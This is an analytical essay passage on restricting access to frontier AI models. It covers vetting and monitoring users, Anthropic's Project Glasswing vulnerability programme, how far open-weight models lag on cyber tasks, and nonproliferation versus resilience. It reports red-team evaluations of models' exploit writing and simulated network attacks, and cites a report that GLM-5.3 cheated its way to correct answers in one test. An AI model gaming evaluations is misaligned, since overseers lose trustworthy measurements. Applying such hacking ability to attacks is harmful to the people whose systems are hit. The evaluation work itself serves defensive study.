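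The checks are much weaker if the institute itself is secretly working for a weapons programme. The person in charge of insider threats would be part of the plot, and nobody would send OpenAI a report within 24 hours. An indemnity wouldn't deter a government that is prepared to build a biological weapon.

The remaining protection would come from the questions Anthropic asks about an organisation's country and customers. Those questions also keep out honest foreign laboratories, but a developer that dropped them to make access fairer would make it easier for a hostile state to get in. It could limit the unfairness by applying them only to the few abilities that would help a state with its own experts, since a competent national laboratory gains little from advice that any virology graduate could give.

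Past behaviour is better evidence of trustworthiness than a degree. Someone who has reported software flaws for years has repeatedly had the chance to exploit them and, as far as anyone knows, has not done so. Anthropic accepts this kind of record in its cyber programme. Biology has no close equivalent, though a history of published work and safety inspections is harder to fake than a job title.

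Monitoring gives the provider more evidence about users after it has approved them. Anthropic requires participants in its cyber programme to let it keep their data, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. If a vaccine researcher who said she would study influenza starts asking how to make an unrelated toxin, the provider learns more from that change than it would from a single question from a stranger.

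The acceptable risk depends mostly on how much the research benefits other people. Suppose a developer could give 1,000 virologists access, saving each of them $20,000 worth of time a year, or $20 million in total. An epidemic that killed a million people would cost about $8 trillion, at roughly $8 million per life. If the saved time were the only benefit, the developer should admit the virologists only if doing so raised the yearly chance of such an epidemic by less than 1 in 400,000. If their work also had a 1% chance each year of producing a treatment that saved 10,000 lives, the expected benefit would be about $820 million a year, and the acceptable risk would rise to about 1 in 10,000.

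Nobody can measure a risk that small by counting attacks, but the developer can still ask how much the model would help someone who is already an expert. Giving the model to a virologist who could make the virus without it adds little risk. The best candidates for special access are people who could do much more good with the model but only slightly more harm. A credential alone doesn't identify them, and neither company's published requirements directly address how much the model would add to what an applicant can already do.

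## Early access for defenders and the spread of open-weight models

A security team with Mythos 5 is ahead of attackers only until the attackers can use an equally good model. Someone might steal the weights or resell an approved account, but it is more likely that another developer will publish an open-weight model with the same abilities. If others will soon reproduce an ability, restricting it only delays attackers' access. Whether that delay justifies the loss of legitimate use depends on how long it lasts and what people do in that time.

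OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, releasing it in stages from February to November, smaller versions first. OpenAI and outside researchers used the time to study misuse, and OpenAI trained a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest version's text. But in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the largest version, two students at Brown University released their own copy of it, made with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the staged release. Either the delay worked or GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The second seems more likely, because the students' copy did no obvious harm.

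### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better at hacking than anything the public could use. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

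By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

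On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries mostly missing from the first group. The new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. Many of them supply code to other organisations, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

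Choosing suppliers makes sense because one fix in shared code can protect everyone who uses it. But Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. With about 200 members, Glasswing had reached at most one in a thousand of them. The verification programmes later admitted more people. SecurityWeek reported that, from August, business customers could also use Mythos 5 to scan their code through Claude Security.

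### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic's May update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners fixed. The best record covers a separate effort, in which Anthropic used Claude to scan open-source software. These are the totals that Anthropic (2026) published for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
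| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and less than 2% of everything Claude had flagged. In June, the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%, so the share of reported flaws that were patched has since doubled.

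The bottleneck is the people who check and fix the flaws. Anthropic pays six security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November, the firms had reviewed only 6,376 flaws. After that, a maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer, has to design a fix. A serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Patrick Garrity, who tracks software flaws for the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 of which had appeared since September. The ledger almost certainly misses some fixes, because Garrity also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and most such entries come with a patch. Anthropic's 629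 is probably nearer the truth, though it is still a small number after seven months.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real, because the ledger contains more than 1,600 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly explains the discrepancy. The percentage includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the maintainer won't fix, so it measures how often Claude correctly identifies a bug, which is considerably higher than how often it finds a new bug worth fixing.

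Since October, Anthropic has also offered maintainers free scans whose results nobody checks before the maintainers receive them. Their quality seems to vary a lot. Testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), and Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said the reports were sometimes better than those written by people. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, had a worse experience. Of 34 reports he analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Curl's code has been closely inspected for years, so it may have few serious bugs left, but Stenberg still had to read the reports.

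Organizations fixed flaws much faster when they had found them in their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to the public. Some of those flaws may have been easy ones, but the comparison suggests that many defenders needed staff and tools more than Mythos. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denying that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complaining that Anthropic won't release the details that would let others check.

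A patch protects only those who install it. Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat estimates that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. The patch can also help attackers, because it shows which code was wrong. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits. The Atlantic Council cites a test in which Mythos Preview produced working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows within hours, for about $2,000 each. A company that installs updates slowly can therefore be in more danger in the weeks after a fix is published than in the months before.

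Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could also mean that maintainers fixed the flaws in time.

Anthropic and others have since put more money into repair. According to TNW (2026), the $35 million fund Anthropic announced in August will pay for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating the work so that other projects can copy it, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack. Red Hat and IBM had already announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and deliver tested patches. Both efforts started after the head start began, so they used some of it getting organised.

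### How far behind open-weight models are

The marginal risk of a closed model falls as open-weight models catch up. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding the closed one prevents very little and still costs its users just as much. Estimates of the lag differ:

| Open-weight model | Date of estimate | Field | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | General | 8 |
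| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| GLM-5.3 | By November 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | General | 3 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | General | 6 |

The December estimates come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by Sebastian Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher. For each open model, he finds the first day that a publicly available closed model scored as high on a general index. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had been available for 93 days by then and for 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was level with Fable 5, which had been available for 177 days.

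This method leaves out models that only selected partners can use. Because it uses public release dates, it understates the head start of defenders who got a restricted model months earlier.

The eight-month figure comes from CAISI, the US government's testing centre. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that CAISI saw the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an independent index showed it holding steady. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed well enough to undermine officials' estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights were released.

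In cybersecurity the gap has been wider. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that on the short tasks it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the simulated attacks it matched those released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. But the closed models in this comparison were older than Mythos Preview, which was a much larger advance than usual, so the result doesn't show how soon open models will match it.

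GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry combined several tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, and found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On one test of exploit writing, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Mythos Preview had come out in April, so the lag on this test was only about four months. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen realistic attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

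British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 together in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven. The network had no defenders or alarms, so the results show what the model can do to a small, badly protected company but reveal much less about what it could do to a bank.

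A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six or seven months behind can handle tasks only about 40% as long.

The evidence is weakest for biology. None of these estimates covers biology separately, and AISI warns against applying its result to other fields. Kimi K3.1 Pro now has a higher general score than Fable 5, the model for which Anthropic blocked nearly all biology requests in June. If biology skill rises with general skill, anyone has been able to download a model with similar biology skill since 4 November, and the filters on Fable 5 now prevent much less than they did at launch. But a general score is a poor measure of skill in virology, especially if a developer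 left biological data out of training. Testing Kimi K3.1 Pro on the tasks that worried Anthropic would be a much better way to compare the two models' biology skills.

Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested setup needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. The best open model that fits on a single server performed well below the top models. So criminals can't run the strongest models on their own computers, but they can rent access cheaply. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about $85 with the closed models used for comparison.

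On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, CyberScoop reported. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other companies' closed models. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers turned to substitutes, as drug users did after OxyContin changed, though here the substitutes were mostly weaker than the restricted product. Because attackers also kept using closed models through resold access, the open-weight lag overstates how long a restriction keeps an ability away from criminals.

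### What a six-month head start is worth

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, attackers exploit 300 of the flaws before users install a fix. Each exploited flaw costs $10 million, for a total of $3 billion.

The developer could instead give the model only to defenders for six months, until an open-weight model catches up. Attackers can't exploit the flaws that defenders fix in that time, but they still exploit 30% of the rest. If defenders fix a share f of the flaws, early access prevents f × $3 billion of damage. Everyone else loses six months of use, which costs $600 million if use is worth $100 million a month. The delay then pays for itself only if defenders fix at least 20% of the flaws.

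| What the developer withholds | Flaws closed in six months | Damage prevented | Value of lost use | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 12% | $360 million | $600 million | Loss of $240 million |
| The whole model | 50% | $1.5 billion | $600 million | Gain of $900 million |
| Only its hacking ability | 12% | $360 million | $120 million | Gain of $240 million |
| Only its hacking ability | 50% | $1.5 billion | $120 million | Gain of $1.38 billion |

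The 12% matches the share of reported open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by November. At that rate, withholding the whole model does more harm than good. In the last two rows, the developer gives everyone the model with its hacking ability filtered, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and this is assumed to save four-fifths of the lost use. The restriction then breaks even if defenders fix only 4% of the flaws. A developer can combine faster repairs with lighter restrictions, since both help.

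Attackers with resold accounts would make the head start less valuable. If the head start prevented only three-quarters as much damage, the break-even share for the whole model would rise from 20% to about 27%. But the example assumes that each flaw does its damage once. If attackers would do new damage every month while they had the model, keeping the model from them for six months would prevent six months of damage even if nobody fixed any flaws.

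Halving the lag more than halves the time defenders have to find and report flaws, because repairs take up part of the lag. If maintainers need two weeks to write a patch and companies need 40 days to install it, a flaw has to reach the maintainer at least 54 days before attackers catch up. A six-month lag therefore leaves defenders about 126 days, and a three-month lag leaves about 36, or roughly 70% less. Getting companies to install patches in 10 days instead of 40 would add 30 days, without delaying anyone's access to the model.

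### Whether to prevent the spread or prepare for it

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, argue for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, much as governments do with uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard their models' weights against theft, and models would have strong safeguards. The three expect rivals such as the United States and China to cooperate on this much, since neither wants terrorists to have such tools.

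Some evidence from 2026 supports that expectation. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. The same month, Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it didn't want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

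That is a real sacrifice by a company competing to have the best open model, but it didn't stop the spread, since the filtered model still scored higher than its predecessor. Under its stated aim, Moonshot can also match whatever closed models can already do. That would keep open models from overtaking closed ones but let the lag shrink to almost nothing.

Raschka's figures suggest roughly how much time Chinese restraint could give defenders. Without any Chinese open-weight models, the leading open-weight model would have been Amazon Ergo, and the general lag would have been about six months instead of three. Three extra months would be useful to defenders, but to give them years, governments would need to restrict American developers too.

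In "Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse" (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that trying to prevent the spread altogether is a mistake. The first model with a new ability is very expensive, she says, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. Stopping everyone would take ever more intrusive control over who may use computers, which raises the same worry about concentrated power as licensing does. Toner suggests using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when many people can get one. The buffer won't last forever, but it gives society warning of the danger and time to prepare.

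Glasswing is close to a direct test of this idea. Toner was right that there would be a buffer and that it would end. In June Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and by August an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview on one test, though it was further behind on others. The results also show that a buffer does little for people who can't act on a warning. Mozilla had engineers ready and fixed hundreds of flaws, but volunteer maintainers received thousands of reports and had patched only about one in eight by November. A developer planning another head start should probably hire people to check and repair code before sending out reports.

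Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand attacks and recover from them. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on the models' abilities. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

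The National Cyber Security Centre's report from the same month fits this view. If ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, a hospital gains more from installing updates and requiring a second login step than from delaying a model's release by another few months. These measures also work against attackers who use stolen accounts, and legitimate users of AI lose nothing.

But slow organisations are also a problem for resilience. If large companies take 40 days to patch a critical flaw they already know about, telling them to become more resilient may not achieve much before the next model arrives. The report also describes attacks from a single autumn, by people using models that were mostly weaker than Mythos. Basic precautions might stop a smaller share of attacks by models that can find new flaws on their own, because those flaws have no patch yet.

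The three positions are easier to combine than the disagreements between them suggest, at least in cybersecurity. A few months of restricted access is enough time to fix a lot of code if someone has paid for the engineers. Biology is harder because protection against a virus can't be downloaded like a software patch. Governments could fairly quickly require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but building vaccine factories or improving ventilation in schools and offices takes years, far longer than any lag in the table. A six-month buffer therefore helps less in biology, which strengthens the case for keeping dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models.
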